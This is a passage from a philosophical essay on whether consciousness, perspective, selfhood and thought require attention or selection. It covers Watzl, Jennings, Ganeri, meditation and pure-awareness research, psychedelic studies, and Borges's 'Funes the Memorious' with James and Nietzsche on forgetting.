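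Watzl also appeals to the idea that consciousness must be differentiated. It is hard to imagine that a photodiode, a simple light sensor, is conscious, and he thinks this is partly because its supposed perspective would contain no differentiation. Yet Nora's experience could contain many differences without any priorities, because a hum and a voice sound different. Watzl replies that differences in what a subject hears or sees aren't enough, and that there must also be differentiation within the subject's own point of view. His opponents deny that this further differentiation is needed, so the photodiode example is unlikely to persuade them.

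On one rival account, a point of view is a location in space and time. Nora hears the party from where she stands, with her friend's voice close by and the music further off. Watzl answers that some experiences, such as moods and conscious thoughts, have no spatial structure, and that a subject could have several spatial experiences that don't fit into a single space. If so, spatial structure can't be essential to experience.

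A defender of the rival account could say that Nora's gloomy mood belongs to her point of view because she is standing there, even though the mood doesn't seem to be anywhere. But a camera on a shelf also has a location, and it has no point of view in the relevant sense. Location helps explain which point of view Nora has, but not why she has one. Time doesn't explain this either, because all the guests have experiences at the same moment without sharing a point of view.

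Another rival account is that a point of view is the way things appear to a subject. Crane says that mental states are directed at something and present it under a certain aspect, as when a round penny looks elliptical from an angle. Watzl makes three objections:

- Some conscious states, such as nausea or a mood, don't seem to present anything.
- The account doesn't explain why a subject's experiences form a single field with a fringe.
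- The elliptical look appears to be a feature of the penny in those circumstances, and not something the subject contributes.

Philosophers who think that every conscious state is about something will reject the first objection. The second objection depends on the assumption that whatever gives experience a point of view must also unify it, which they may not accept.

The third is better. Anyone in your seat would see the same elliptical penny, so the look doesn't belong to you in particular, while your attention is plainly your own contribution. But two guests could give the same things the same priorities, ranking the friend's voice above the story and the story above the hum, and still have separate points of view. Watzl therefore needs something besides the ranking to explain why a point of view belongs to one subject rather than another.

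### Whether unity comes before priority

Watzl answers this in *Consciousness is something you do*, on The Brains Blog. He writes that one person's total experience can't be integrated with anyone else's. Nothing one guest hears is peripheral to anything the other hears, so their experiences remain separate even if both have the same ranking. On this account, having a perspective and having a unified experience are two aspects of the same thing, and attention matters because it unifies experience.

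This is part of a second argument for his conclusion, which is that attention would explain three features of consciousness at once:

- *Unity.* There is something it is like to listen to jazz, look at the scenery and taste chocolate all together, because attention relates these experiences to one another.
- *Perspective.* Each unified experience is separate from every other.
- *Introspective access.* When you move your finger, you know that you are moving it without having to observe it, and you know in the same way that you are attending to something. Since attending is what unites your experiences, you also have reason to believe that you are having them.

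The explanation of introspective access is the least complete. It relies on our active control of attention, but Watzl accepts that we sometimes have no control, as when our attention drifts or a strong emotion grips us. Even then, we still seem to know that we are conscious.

In a comment on the post, the philosopher Tom McClelland questions the explanation of unity. He suggests that the voice and the hum may have to belong to one experience before one can have priority over the other, just as two runners must be in the same race before one can beat the other. If so, attention presupposes unity and can't explain it. McClelland also asks why relations in space or time couldn't unify experiences if relations of priority can.

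Watzl replies that unity might come first, but he prefers the view that priority explains it. He doubts that any other single relation could unify experience, since experience can be spatially disunified. He also allows for Farid Masrour's view that many different relations together unify experience, but objects that it would leave unity and introspective access unconnected, while attention explains both.

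That is a good reason to prefer Watzl's theory for minds like ours, which have all three features, but it is much weaker support for a claim about every possible mind. If several relations can unify experiences, other relations might unify a mind without priorities. That mind would then have a perspective in the sense that nobody else's experience could be integrated with its own.

### Whether attention supplies the foreground

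The third premise says that the relevant foreground and background come from attention. Watzl supports it by elimination, since he thinks the only other candidates are spatial. He also argues that attention does more than change how things look or sound. Marisa Carrasco and her colleagues did find that an attended patch with 22% contrast looks like an unattended patch with 28%, but Watzl points out that we can reproduce such effects without attention. Turning up the saxophone's microphone while someone attends to something else doesn't make their experience like listening to the saxophone.

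Jonathan Mitchell, in *The Phenomenal Contribution of Attention*, agrees with Watzl on this point. He describes someone who has lost their glasses and focuses on the leftmost of several blurry objects. The object stands out to them, but it doesn't become any less blurry.

So attention probably does give experience a structure, but some foregrounds may not come from attention. In the drawing that people can see either as a vase or as two faces, one shape becomes the figure and the rest becomes the ground. The Gestalt psychologist Kurt Koffka noted in 1922 that the part he attended to usually became the figure, but he described this as one thing depending on another, not as the two being identical. Watzl accepts that attention affects figure and ground in many cases but not all. He can reply that figure and ground are too limited to organize a whole mind, because they don't rank an itch against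 a melody.

Mitchell more directly criticizes Watzl's view that when something is salient, we feel an instruction to reorganize our experience. When we hear a fire alarm, for example, the instruction is roughly to put the experience of the alarm at the center. Mitchell, developing an objection by Wayne Wu, thinks this instruction has the wrong target. Someone who sees a fire at the end of a corridor needs to respond to the fire, and an instruction to rearrange their own experiences would be a distraction. Mitchell calls this the "mental tinkering" objection.

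Mitchell adds that people prioritize the fire over a beeping phone, not one experience over another. People sometimes try to rearrange their experiences, for instance by using a therapeutic technique to turn away from intrusive thoughts. He thinks this is rare and different from ordinary attention, and that Watzl's account makes the two look too similar.

Mitchell doesn't regard these objections as decisive, and the Perspective Argument could hold without the felt instructions, since it requires only that experiences have an order. But if we mainly prioritize things in the world, the order among our experiences may, as Mitchell suggests, merely result from that. It would then be less plausible that this order is part of what experience *is*.

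Mitchell's own view, which he takes from Edmund Husserl, is that we are aware of a perceptual field before we consciously attend to anything. The field already has structure, including "prominences" that may draw our attention. When we attend, we pick something out from the field, and the rest remains as background. If this is correct, things can stand out to someone who isn't yet attending, and differences in salience might provide a point of view without attention. However, if selective attention is any process that gives some information priority over the rest, a sound that stands out may already have received attention. The disagreement would then be about whether attention has to be something the subject does.

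### Experience outside the focus, and equal weight

Watzl says that consciousness requires attention, and also that we can be conscious of things outside the focus of attention. The two claims are compatible because this fringe of experience is still part of an attention system. If Nora faintly experiences the fridge's hum while she listens to her friend, the hum belongs to her experience by ranking below the voice, so it is not a counterexample to the claim that consciousness requires attention.

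A mind that weights everything equally is a harder case. Under the definitions in the 2014 paper, it would not be unified. If none of the sounds Nora hears is peripheral to any other, no steps lead from one to another, and each sound forms its own attention system. But if the hum alone became slightly peripheral to the rest, steps through the hum would connect every sound to every other, and all the sounds would form one system. It is hard to believe that the unity of a mind could depend on such a small change.

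In a comment on Watzl's other post, McClelland imagined a similar case, an enhanced subject who could give everything equal priority, and asked whether this was impossible on Watzl's view. Watzl replied that it was possible if we replace "is peripheral to" with "is at least as central as", which allows ties. All of Nora's sounds could then belong to a single "flat" structure. Watzl added that the creature must also be able to have structures that aren't flat, because otherwise, he thinks, it makes little sense to speak of attention.

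This reply considerably weakens the perspective claim. A flat structure has no foreground, so Watzl can no longer say that having a point of view is the same as having a foreground and a background. He can say only that a mind must be capable of differences in salience to have a point of view. A mind with that capacity could weight everything equally for an afternoon and still have a point of view.

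The condition also has an odd consequence. Suppose two minds hear the party for an hour in exactly the same flat way, but only one could have listened differently. Watzl would apparently have to say that only that one was conscious, because of an ability neither mind used during that hour. That fits poorly with his view that consciousness is an activity.

The opposite extreme is a mind that experiences only one thing. By Watzl's definition, a single experience is connected to itself, so it should count as a very small attention system. Yet he also says that a completely undifferentiated experience seems impossible, because it wouldn't give anyone a perspective. Some reports of minimal phenomenal experience, in which people describe awareness with almost no content, may test that claim.

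### Jennings's case for a self

Jennings thinks that if attention ranks the parts of an experience, a self does the ranking. *Practical Realism about the Self* starts from the difference between paying attention and having it grabbed. A social media app grabs your attention with a sudden red notification, while a teacher who wants students to pay attention tries to show them why the material should interest them. Jennings argues that we approach people differently in these cases because we assume they have a self that can direct attention, which the teacher has to involve and the app tries to bypass. She adopts the philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker's principle that we should accept the existence of whatever our everyday practices imply, even if science hasn't yet explained it.

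Jennings also says that this self might be a large-scale pattern of brain activity. When people direct their attention by their goals, which psychologists call top-down attention, signals come back from the prefrontal cortex after a delay, which gives more of the brain time to contribute. The resulting activity takes the form of slow, large-amplitude waves, and faster local activity can affect behavior only at certain points in these waves.

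In psychological terms, the self is the set of a person's interests, meaning their tendencies to seek out and respond to certain things. When two interests conflict, the self chooses between them by weighing them against all the others. For example, Nora may want to hear both her friend's news and the end of the stranger's story. If most of her other interests favor keeping the friend, she listens to the friend.

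Jennings calls this self emergent because the brain activity is necessary for it but not sufficient. There must also be a body, whose limits make it necessary to resolve conflicts. She also thinks the self has causal powers of its own, since it determines how its parts contribute.

The argument from everyday practice may not establish this much. In one of Jennings's examples, a pedestrian hesitates at a crosswalk because it is up to the driver whether to stop. But the driver could simply be a whole human being. Baker herself believed in persons and denied that there are selves inside them. The brain evidence suggests that large-scale activity controls local activity, but someone who denies the self can accept that and describe it as one system in the brain regulating others.

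On Jennings's account, a being that never selected would have no self, because it would never resolve a conflict between its interests. If it also had no limits, it would lack the conditions under which selves arise. It might still have experience, since *The Attending Mind* (Jennings, 2020) argues that we can experience the world without attention by relying on habits and skills. A person who stopped selecting for an hour would still be a self, since what matters, according to Jennings's *The death and rebirth of attention*, is the ability to set priorities.

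### Ganeri's attention without a self

Jonardon Ganeri also thinks that attention explains what people have used the self to explain, but he concludes that we can do without the self. His 2017 book *Attention, Not Self* argues for this by drawing on Buddhaghosa, a fifth-century Buddhist philosopher who wrote in Pāli. In *Attention to Greatness*, Ganeri calls the view he rejects the Authorship View, on which an inner agent is the author of a person's mental acts. Buddhaghosa compared a human being to a marionette that seems to direct itself, though it moves only through strings and wood. Ganeri's comparison is a self-driving vehicle, in which systems for perception, movement and planning interact without a driver.

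Ganeri doesn't think this makes the mind passive. Attention is already an activity, as when someone picks out one leaf among many, or repeats a phone number while looking for a piece of paper. He thinks people come to believe in an inner author partly through a logical mistake. Every act has something we can call its agent, but it doesn't follow that all acts have the same agent.

Jennings doesn't make that mistake. She argues that there is one self because something has to weigh each interest against all the others. In *Too much attention, too little self?*, she replies that Ganeri's own theory includes something very similar. He describes *citta*, roughly mind or consciousness, as a unified and emergent system, and links it to cognitive control. She asks why it shouldn't count as a self. As she reads him, Ganeri thinks it emerges only at a certain level of description, while she thinks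 such a system really has powers that its parts lack. So they agree on much of how attention works, and disagree mainly about whether the system that controls it is more than its parts.

Two other critics question the role Ganeri gives to attention. In a review of Ganeri's *Attention, Not Self*, Watzl (2018) points out that Ganeri denies that attention is a single kind of thing, yet puts it at the center of his explanations. If "attention" were only a label for a list of different processes, Ganeri could drop the word without losing anything. Watzl suggests that the processes might share more than a name, just as a person, a circulatory system and food can all be called healthy in different but related senses.

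In *Jonardon Ganeri's Transcultural Philosophy of Attention*, Evan Thompson (2020) doubts that Buddhaghosa gave attention such a central role. Thompson thinks the mind's directedness toward objects is more basic, and that attention modifies it by making some things prominent and others peripheral. On this view, a mind could be aware of objects without giving any of them priority. He also says that some exalted states of meditative concentration may go beyond attention as we now understand it.

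On Ganeri's view, a being that never selects would lack more than it would on Jennings's. According to Jennings, Ganeri holds that attention is necessary for conscious experience. One of the two kinds of attention he requires, which he calls placing, works by excluding distractions, so a being that never excluded anything would have no experience. Like everyone else, it would lack the kind of self that Ganeri rejects, but it would also lack the activity that makes a human life look as if someone were directing it.

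Jennings doubts that placing is attention in Ganeri's sense, an ongoing structuring of experience and action. If placing keeps distractions from reaching even the first stages of visual processing, it determines what enters experience but doesn't structure that experience. In that case, Ganeri requires something closer to filtering than to a difference in weight, and we would need a separate reason to think that no mind could have experience without filtering.

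### Subjects with interests

In a comment on The Brains Blog, Watzl says that a unified subject and a unified attention system go together, but he is neutral about which explains the other and about whether the self does the attending. A being that could never select would have no attention system and so, on this view, no unified subject. In *Consciousness and no self?*, Watzl (2018) thinks that something in consciousness looks a lot like a self that controls the mind as a charioteer would, especially when we resist a distraction, though he doesn't argue against the Buddhist denial of such a self.

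Jennings has since defended a stronger claim with the neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell (not the Mitchell who criticizes Watzl). Closer To Truth's *Mitchell and Jennings's Consciousness Needs a Subject* explains that, in their view, to be conscious is to be a subject, a living being with interests, and that such subjects came before consciousness in evolution. When you see red, you experience being the one who sees it. You have a point of view partly because you are physically somewhere and partly because you are a "locus of concern", and you are a self that continues through time. Mitchell and Jennings (2025), in *Consciousness needs a subject*, define this subjectivity by relations between the subject and the world, between parts of the subject, and through time, so they think artificial systems may be able to have it too.

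This is compatible with Jennings's earlier claim that we can have experience without attention. A pianist absorbed in a sonata still has interests, even when she isn't using them to direct her attention. But if interests are tendencies to seek out some things and not others, a being that had any would sooner or later give something priority, unless something prevented it. A being that by its nature never selects would therefore have no interests, so it wouldn't be a subject, and on the newer view it wouldn't be conscious either.

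The idea of a locus of concern also suggests another account, on which having a point of view might consist in caring about things. Suppose Nora hears every sound at the party with equal prominence, but wants her friend to be happy and doesn't care about the fridge. Things matter to her in a way they don't to the other guests. Watzl could reply that concern always shows up as prominence. In people it often does, which may be why we notice our own names, but he hasn't shown that it must in every possible mind. If the account is right, a mind that was indifferent to everything would have no point of view, but a mind that cared about something could have one while experiencing everything with equal weight, at least until it had to act on what it cared about.

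## Experience with little or no focus

Watzl thinks a completely undifferentiated experience is impossible, but some meditators say they have had one. They describe being awake and aware with no thoughts, feelings or perceptions, and no sense of being anyone in particular. Writers on meditation call this "pure awareness". Some people report something similar from deep, dreamless sleep.

If nothing is present in an experience, nothing in it can have priority or stand out. These states therefore look like counterexamples to both the experience claim and the perspective claim. Nora's experience might be empty in this way if she sat in a dark, silent room and her thoughts stopped. An experience can also lack a focus because it is full and no part of it stands out, as when Nora hears her friend, the stranger, the music and the fridge equally. Only the full kind resembles unlimited awareness, and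 an empty experience without selection wouldn't show that a full one is possible.

### Minimal phenomenal experience

In *Minimal phenomenal experience*, Metzinger (2020) looks for the simplest form of consciousness and takes pure awareness as his main candidate. He works from sixteen descriptions, mostly by meditators and contemplative writers. In the purest cases people are wide awake but have no perceptions, thoughts or emotions, no sense of time or place, and no sense of being a self that does anything. One meditator describes experiencing a deep silence a couple of times a week, with no awareness of where they are or of time passing.

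People often call pure awareness "unbounded". Metzinger takes this to mean that it has no boundary for attention to cross, rather than that it seems enormous. When you look at a red patch next to a green one, by contrast, your attention can cross from one to the other. He concludes that pure awareness is like a space with neither center nor periphery. If he is right, it lacks the foreground and background that Watzl argues every point of view must have.

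Metzinger allows for degrees of the experience. Someone who walks with a quiet mind while still seeing the path has it in a weak sense. He calls the much rarer state in which nothing else is present a "full-absorption episode", but doubts that even this state is literally without content. He hypothesizes that the brain is representing its own alertness, its general readiness to perceive and know things, and that people describe this very abstract content as emptiness.

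### What meditators report, and how far to trust them

Gamma and Metzinger (2021), in *The Minimal Phenomenal Experience questionnaire (MPE-92M)*, surveyed meditators online in early 2020. Of the 2,466 people who answered the opening question, 91.5% said they had experienced pure awareness at least once. Participants then chose one such experience and answered 92 questions about it, mostly by moving a slider between 0 and 100. Of the 3,627 responses received, 1,403 were usable. The median age of these respondents was 52, 77% meditated regularly, and 63% answered in German.

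The researchers used factor analysis, which groups questions that people tend to answer alike, and settled on 12 groups. One covers time, effort and desire, so people who felt time passing also tended to report making an effort. Others cover peace and silence, wakefulness, and an awareness that seems to know itself without belonging to a self. The 12 groups account for only 44% of the variation in the answers, and different statistical criteria gave anywhere from 4 to 14 groups.

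This survey asked about perceptions of objects, movement and the body during the experience, and Gamma and Metzinger conclude that pure awareness can occur alongside them. Participants still tended to agree that pure awareness was the simplest kind of experience they knew, with a median rating of 80. The survey also asked whether they knew at the time that they could control their attention if they wanted to.

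The survey results also call for caution. Participants answered two slightly different versions of a question about a non-visual quality of radiance, and only about half gave ratings within 10 points of each other. The wording may explain some of the difference, but participants' idea of what they were describing may also have drifted during the survey. Many had practiced for years in traditions that teach what pure awareness is like, which could have shaped their answers. Some seem to have chosen their most dramatic experience rather than a typical one.

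Memory is a more basic problem. Gamma and Metzinger define a full-absorption episode by what people can later report, but someone who remembers only awareness may have had faint sensations and forgotten them. It is also puzzling how anyone could remember an experience as an event in their own life if it didn't seem to happen to a self. Gamma and Metzinger suggest that people might add the self when they recall the experience, but nobody has gathered the evidence to test this.

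Someone who reports an empty experience may have had no experience at all. *Behavioral, experiential, and physiological signatures of mind blanking* reports that when awake people say their minds were blank, distant parts of the cortex share less information and the usual brain signs of conscious access are missing. It suggests that this may be a waking state without conscious content. *Endogenous suspension of phenomenal consciousness during extended cessation* describes advanced meditators who enter a state it treats as a temporary absence of experience, though this also depends on what the meditators say afterwards.

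People from many traditions who describe pure awareness insist that they stayed awake inside. Brain recordings can't easily confirm this because, as *Without birth, without death* points out, researchers would have to separate the signs of pure awareness from those of any bliss, imagery or sense of unity that comes with it. The reports are good evidence that people can be awake with very little going on in their minds, but much weaker evidence that anyone has had an experience with no content or structure.

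### Awareness in dreamless sleep

In lucid dreamless sleep, people are supposedly aware but not dreaming. Alcaraz-Sánchez, Demšar and colleagues (2022), in *Nothingness Is All There Is*, looked for cases among 573 survey respondents, interviewed 18 of them, and analyzed 12 reports of what they call a "nothingness phase". For four people it began when a lucid dream dissolved, and for five it began as they fell asleep. The other three simply found themselves aware of nothing.

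Most of these experiences had some content and a sense of self. Eight of the 12 people kept a minimal sense of themselves without a body, and one identified with a sphere of light. Six described their attention as wide and unfocused, but another felt it moving from place to place in a room. The report closest to an experience without a subject is from someone who was aware only of a tapping in the chest. The tapping seemed to this person to feel itself, and they took it to be their own experience only afterwards.

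Alcaraz-Sánchez and colleagues didn't record anyone's sleep, so they can't say which stage of sleep people were in, or whether they were asleep. A later study, *Exploring "lucid sleep" and altered states of consciousness using meditation* (2025), used wearable EEGs and describes four people who had five episodes of lucid sleep in a laboratory. Only one episode was dreamless, which is too few to show what dreamless lucid sleep is usually like.

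### Whether an empty experience can have a structure

Chaturvedi (2022), in *Attentional structuring, subjectivity, and the ubiquity of reflexive inner awareness*, argues that a theory like Watzl's can accommodate pure awareness even if some experiences are as empty as Metzinger says. On his version, you are acquainted with your own point of view because you are aware of how attention is structuring your experience. Pure awareness is a problem for this account because it seems to contain nothing to structure and no change that would reveal attention at work.

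Chaturvedi suggests that attention is spread evenly over the whole experience, which would give it a structure. He uses the relation "is at least as central as", which Watzl introduced to allow for ties. Every experience is at least as central as itself, so even an experience without parts has a minimal structure with one member.

This answer makes the claim that experience requires an attentional structure almost empty. Everything is at least as central as itself, just as everyone is at least as tall as themselves. If that is enough for an attentional structure, no experience could lack one, and we learn nothing about attention from the claim.

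Chaturvedi gives a more substantial answer to the problem of change, which is that the structure needn't change as long as the subject *feels* that it could. Metzinger links pure awareness to alertness, a readiness to respond, so a person in this state might feel that something is about to appear or that they could direct their attention. This would give them a point of view, although Chaturvedi concedes that it might not feel like much of one.

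People could have pure awareness without this feeling, so the claim could be false. The evidence for it is mixed. Some of the survey questions identify people who knew they could control their attention, but Gamma and Metzinger interpret this knowledge as a subtle awareness of self added to pure awareness, not as part of it. It is also hard to see how someone with no sense of time could feel that their experience is about to change. A sleeping person can be ready to respond to a noise without feeling ready, so the brain's alertness doesn't show whether someone has the feeling.

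Chaturvedi argues that if we are always aware of our own experience, Watzl's theory probably explains how, but he doesn't claim to have proved the theory. His reply still gives up part of the experience claim, because evenly spread attention isn't *selective* within the experience, just as it wasn't among Sperling's letters.

Defenders of the experience claim have a better reply, which is that an empty experience could result from extreme selection. If sounds from the street reach a meditator's ears but play no part in the experience, the brain may be filtering them out, and meditation training may partly teach people how to do this. An empty experience would still be a counterexample to the view that every experience has a foreground, but it wouldn't be a case of a person who gives nothing priority.

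### Whether infants take in everything at once

The psychologist Alison Gopnik thinks infants have something closer to a full experience with no center. *Are Babies More Conscious than Adults?* (Schwitzgebel, 2007) reports that she compares infancy to kinds of meditation in which people let go of their focus and become aware of everything at once. She likens adult attention to a spotlight and infant attention to a lantern that lights up many things together.

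Gopnik gives her reasons in Lehrer's interview *What Is It Like to Be a Baby?* When adults attend to something, chemicals called cholinergic transmitters make a small part of the brain more flexible and better at learning, while inhibitory transmitters make other parts less so. Young brains have plenty of cholinergic transmitters, but their inhibitory transmitters aren't yet fully active. Babies are also bad at ignoring things and turn to anything new or interesting. Gopnik compares this to an adult's first days in a foreign city, when everything seems vivid.

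The chemical evidence is indirect. It suggests that a baby's brain is ready to learn from many things, but adults can learn without being conscious of what they learn, so readiness to learn doesn't show that babies have vivid experiences. Gopnik's commentary on Block, *Why babies are more conscious than we are* (2008), is more cautious than its title suggests, allowing that infant consciousness may be accessible in some ways but not others.

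The behavioral evidence suggests that, contrary to the lantern image, some things stand out to babies more than others, since babies turn to whatever is new. Slate's *What's inside a big baby head* (2009), a review of Gopnik's book *The Philosophical Baby*, describes babies as largely at the mercy of their environment. An adult in a strange city can look forward to lunch or think about how to describe the trip to friends, but a baby can't. On this description, babies have attention but lack control over it.

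Infants soon gain some top-down attention as well. *Neural dynamics of prediction and surprise in infants* reports that the brains of 12-month-olds amplified their early responses to events the infants had learned to expect, and responded to surprising events only later. The researchers conclude that attention and expectation already shape vision at that age, though newborns may be different.

In *A survey of views about infant consciousness* (Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers, 2026), most respondents at two leading conferences on consciousness thought that newborns have experience. Large majorities thought infants have sensory and emotional experience, while fewer thought they experience themselves as agents. If the majority is right, experience probably doesn't require deliberate control of attention. It could still require some things to stand out, and nothing we know about infants rules that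 out.

### The brain as a filter

Gopnik thinks brains develop the ability to narrow awareness. Some philosophers have gone further and proposed that brains exist to narrow it. In *Matter and Memory* (1896), the French philosopher Henri Bergson argued that perception works by subtraction, because a body picks out from its surroundings only what it might act on. He thought that our whole past survives, and that the brain lets through only the memories that help with what we are doing now.

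In 1949 the Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad recommended taking this kind of theory more seriously. In his summary, the brain, nerves and senses are "in the main eliminative and not productive". On this view, each person could in principle remember everything that has ever happened to them and perceive everything happening anywhere in the universe, but the brain shuts out nearly all of it so that they can cope. The novelist Aldous Huxley made the idea famous in *The Doors of Perception* (1954), his account of taking mescaline. He called the wider awareness "Mind at Large" and the brain a "reducing valve".

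If this view is right, the experience claim is false, because the wider awareness exists without selection. Selection still matters because it turns that awareness into a particular person's mind. But the view doesn't easily explain who has the wider awareness. Broad's version says that *each person* could perceive everything, which assumes that people are distinct before any filtering. If there is only one Mind at Large, a person whose filter came off would stop being a separate subject rather than gain a wider awareness.

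There is also evidence against the view. If the brain mainly kept things out, brain damage should often let more in, but damage to the visual cortex usually takes sight away, as it did for G.Y. A defender can say that the brain is also a channel, which damage blocks. The theory then predicts the same effects of damage as the ordinary view that brains produce experience, so these effects no longer favor either one.

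In a more modest version, which is easier to test, the brain normally suppresses much of the information it already has, and some drugs weaken this suppression. This version doesn't require any awareness outside the brain, and no drug study could show that such awareness exists.

### Psychedelics and the loss of the sense of self

People who take psychedelics such as LSD or psilocybin sometimes feel the boundary between themselves and the world dissolve, which researchers call ego dissolution. *Ego-dissolution and psychedelics* (2016), by Matthew Nour and colleagues, introduced a short questionnaire to measure it. In an online survey of 691 people, ratings were higher for psychedelics than for cocaine or alcohol, and people who reported more ego dissolution tended to report a stronger feeling of unity.

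In 2012 Robin Carhart-Harris and colleagues scanned the brains of 30 people who had received psilocybin. They found decreases in blood flow and brain activity, especially in regions that connect many others, and noted that this fits Huxley's idea of a reducing valve. But earlier research had found that psilocybin increased the brain's metabolism. A drop in a region's activity also doesn't show that the region had been working as a filter.

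Two studies with 15 participants each looked for brain changes related to ego dissolution. Alexander Lebedev and colleagues, in *Finding the self by losing the self* (2015), gave people psilocybin. Ego dissolution was associated with weaker connections between the medial temporal lobe, which is important for memory, and higher areas of the cortex. It was also associated with a breakdown in the salience network, a set of regions that helps pick out what matters. Enzo Tagliazucchi and colleagues (2016) gave people LSD and found that ego dissolution was associated with more communication between networks that are usually separate.

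Katrin Preller and colleagues tested the filter idea more directly in 2019. The thalamus passes most sensory signals on to the cortex, and one theory holds that psychedelics make it let more of them through. In 25 people, LSD strengthened the influence of the thalamus on the posterior cingulate cortex, an area that is active when people think about themselves. Ketanserin, a drug that blocks one type of serotonin receptor, prevented this effect. The result fits the theory's prediction, but the researchers inferred it from a statistical model of brain activity at rest. They didn't measure whether more sensory information reached people's experience.

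In an earlier experiment that did test attention, Olivia Carter and colleagues (2005) gave eight people psilocybin and asked them to track several moving objects. The participants did worse than on a placebo, although their spatial working memory was not significantly affected, and the researchers suggested that they had become worse at ignoring distractions. Ketanserin didn't remove this deficit, even though it blocks most of psilocybin's subjective effects. The evidence is limited, with only eight participants, but it suggests that weaker filtering isn't enough to cause a psychedelic experience, let alone a loss of self.

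More recent evidence suggests that psychedelics also disrupt the brain's organization. Joshua Siegel and colleagues (2024) scanned seven people repeatedly before, during and after a large dose of psilocybin. Activity across the brain became less synchronized and its networks became less distinct, with the largest changes in the default mode network, which researchers associate with the sense of self. The disruption was greater in people who had stronger experiences, and it decreased when participants did a simple perceptual task. Psilocybin may change how the brain processes information without increasing the amount that gets through.

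The philosophers Chris Letheby and Philip Gerrans (2017) offer an explanation that relies less on filtering. They think the brain normally uses a model of the self to bind information and judge what is relevant to the person. When a psychedelic disrupts this model, things can stand out whether or not they matter to the person's goals. On this account, ego dissolution changes what is salient but doesn't make everything equally salient.

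Huxley's description of his mescaline experience fits a shift in priorities better than it fits his own theory. He became absorbed in a vase of flowers, the legs of a bamboo chair and the folds of his trousers, giving them far more priority than usual, while practical matters lost their interest.

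## Whether thought and meaning require forgetting

Mescaline changed what mattered to Huxley, but he could still recognize flowers, a chair and a pair of trousers. According to the thought claim, a mind that forgot nothing couldn't recognize such things, because it would have no general ideas such as *chair*. Defenders of the claim often cite Jorge Luis Borges's story "Funes the Memorious", which first appeared in the Argentine newspaper *La Nación* on June 7, 1942, as Quian Quiroga recounts in *"Funes the Memorious" and Other Cases of Extraordinary Memory*.

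### Funes and his dog

In Borges's *Funes, el memorioso*, a horse throws Ireneo Funes, a young man from Fray Bentos, Uruguay, and leaves him paralyzed. From then on he perceives everything in full detail and forgets nothing. Where other people see three glasses on a table, Funes sees every shoot and cluster on a vine. It bothers him that the dog he saw from the side at 3:14 has the same name as the dog he saw from the front at 3:15. His own face in the mirror surprises him every time.

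Funes also gives each number its own name. He calls 7,013 "Máximo Pérez" and 7,014 "The Railroad", and within a few days he has passed 24,000. The narrator tries to explain that this is the opposite of a number system. You can see from "365" that there are three hundreds, six tens and five ones, but you can't tell from "The Railroad" that it comes after "Máximo Pérez". Funes doesn't understand, or doesn't want to. The narrator suspects that Funes wasn't very capable of thinking, because to think is to forget differences.

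The narrator's remark suggests an argument:

1. Thought requires general concepts, such as *dog*.
2. To apply a general concept to different things, you have to set aside the differences between them.
3. Someone who forgets nothing can't set differences aside.
4. So someone who forgets nothing can't think.

The first two premises are plausible. Even someone who thinks that one particular dog is barking applies a general concept to it. Anyone who calls both a poodle and a greyhound "dog" ignores their differences.

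The third premise wrongly equates ignoring something with forgetting it. At 3:15, a person with an ordinary memory still remembers how the dog looked at 3:14. They can tell you that it has turned to face them, but they still call it the same dog. Funes therefore has trouble with the dog because he gives the difference too much importance, not because he remembers the earlier minute too well.

Funes manages a good deal of general thought. He learns English, French, Portuguese and Latin, whose words are mostly general. He compares the clouds at dawn on a certain day in 1882 with the grain of a leather binding and the foam an oar once raised, so he can see a likeness between things without losing track of how they differ. He plans to reduce each past day to some 70,000 memories and index them by number, but gives up because he soundly concludes that the task would be endless and useless, which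 is a judgment about all his memories at once. Borges says only that Funes was *almost* incapable of general ideas. And because the story is fiction, it shows only what Borges thought would happen to such a man.

Translators disagree about the key sentence, in which Borges used *olvidar*, the ordinary Spanish verb for forgetting. James Irby's translation, quoted on Active Archives' *Funes the Memorious*, has "To think is to forget differences", and The D&O Diary's *Jorge Luis Borges* (2022) quotes a version with "to forget a difference". Blackman quotes Andrew Hurley's version, "to ignore (or forget) differences". It is less literal but gives Borges a better argument, because the second premise requires only ignoring differences. People also say "forget" when they mean "leave out of account", as in "forget the cost", and Borges may have meant only that.

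Some writers cite the line in support of actual memory loss. The neurologist Scott Small quotes a loose version of it in *Forgetting is more important than remembering*. He says that neurons have one set of molecular machinery for building memories and another for taking them apart, and that someone who sees the details but misses the larger pattern forgets too little.

### James on remembering, Nietzsche on acting

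Two or three times Funes reconstructs an entire day from memory, and each reconstruction takes him an entire day. William James had described this predicament half a century earlier, when he wrote that people who remembered everything would never get ahead with their thinking. James thought we avoid it through what the French psychologist Théodule Ribot called foreshortening, which is recalling a stretch of time without most of the facts that filled it. James quotes with approval Ribot's paradoxical conclusion that forgetting is one condition of remembering. Ribot said that we must forget a vast number of past states totally and many others momentarily.

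Foreshortening requires each act of recall to leave things out, but it doesn't require the memory to lose them. A historian can summarize a war in a page and still keep the full records. What Ribot calls momentary forgetting is just not thinking of something at the time, which isn't forgetting in the sense used here. He argues that total forgetting is necessary because we would otherwise have to work back through every intervening state to reach a distant one. Like James's point about time, this argument doesn't apply to a memory that can go straight to the right moment.

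James seems to have thought that a retentive mind could still think well. In a footnote, he mentions a very accomplished acquaintance who never takes notes and always remembers a fact he has heard. James concludes that how much people retain need have no definite relation to their other mental powers. He also calls the mixture of forgetting and remembering just one instance of the mind's selective activity, which suggests that he considered selection more important than forgetting.

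Nietzsche argues that to act, people have to treat one thing as worth doing and stop caring about nearly everything else. His example is a man seized by passion for a woman or a great idea. The man loses sight of the past, and much of what he used to value no longer moves him. He is unjust to everything he leaves behind, but Nietzsche thinks no artist ever finished a picture, and no general ever won a victory, without having been in such a state. Someone who couldn't forget would never enter it, because he would see everything, including himself, as constantly changing and so would find nothing stable to act on or believe in.

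But the man in the example hasn't lost his memories. Nietzsche says that the man's memory keeps circling tirelessly, though he can now feel the worth of different things. Nietzsche also says that healthy people know how to forget at the right time and remember at the right time, which would be impossible if forgetting destroyed the memory. Philosophy Now quotes his later comparison of forgetting to a concierge who preserves "mental order, calm and decorum". A concierge only keeps visitors out, so the comparison implies that forgotten memories still exist. Nietzsche's reasons therefore support only the claim that an agent must be able to keep some memories from influencing what it does. Basu's siloing would be enough for that, and giving those memories very little weight might be too.

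Inferring that someone with perfect memory would stop believing in themselves is similar to the mistake about the dog. They could remember every small change in themselves over twenty years and still think of those years as one life, just as people think of a changing river as one river. Nietzsche also treats the danger as a matter of degree. He says the most powerful nature imaginable could draw on the entire past without harm, though even it would forget whatever it couldn't absorb.

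### Concepts that keep every instance

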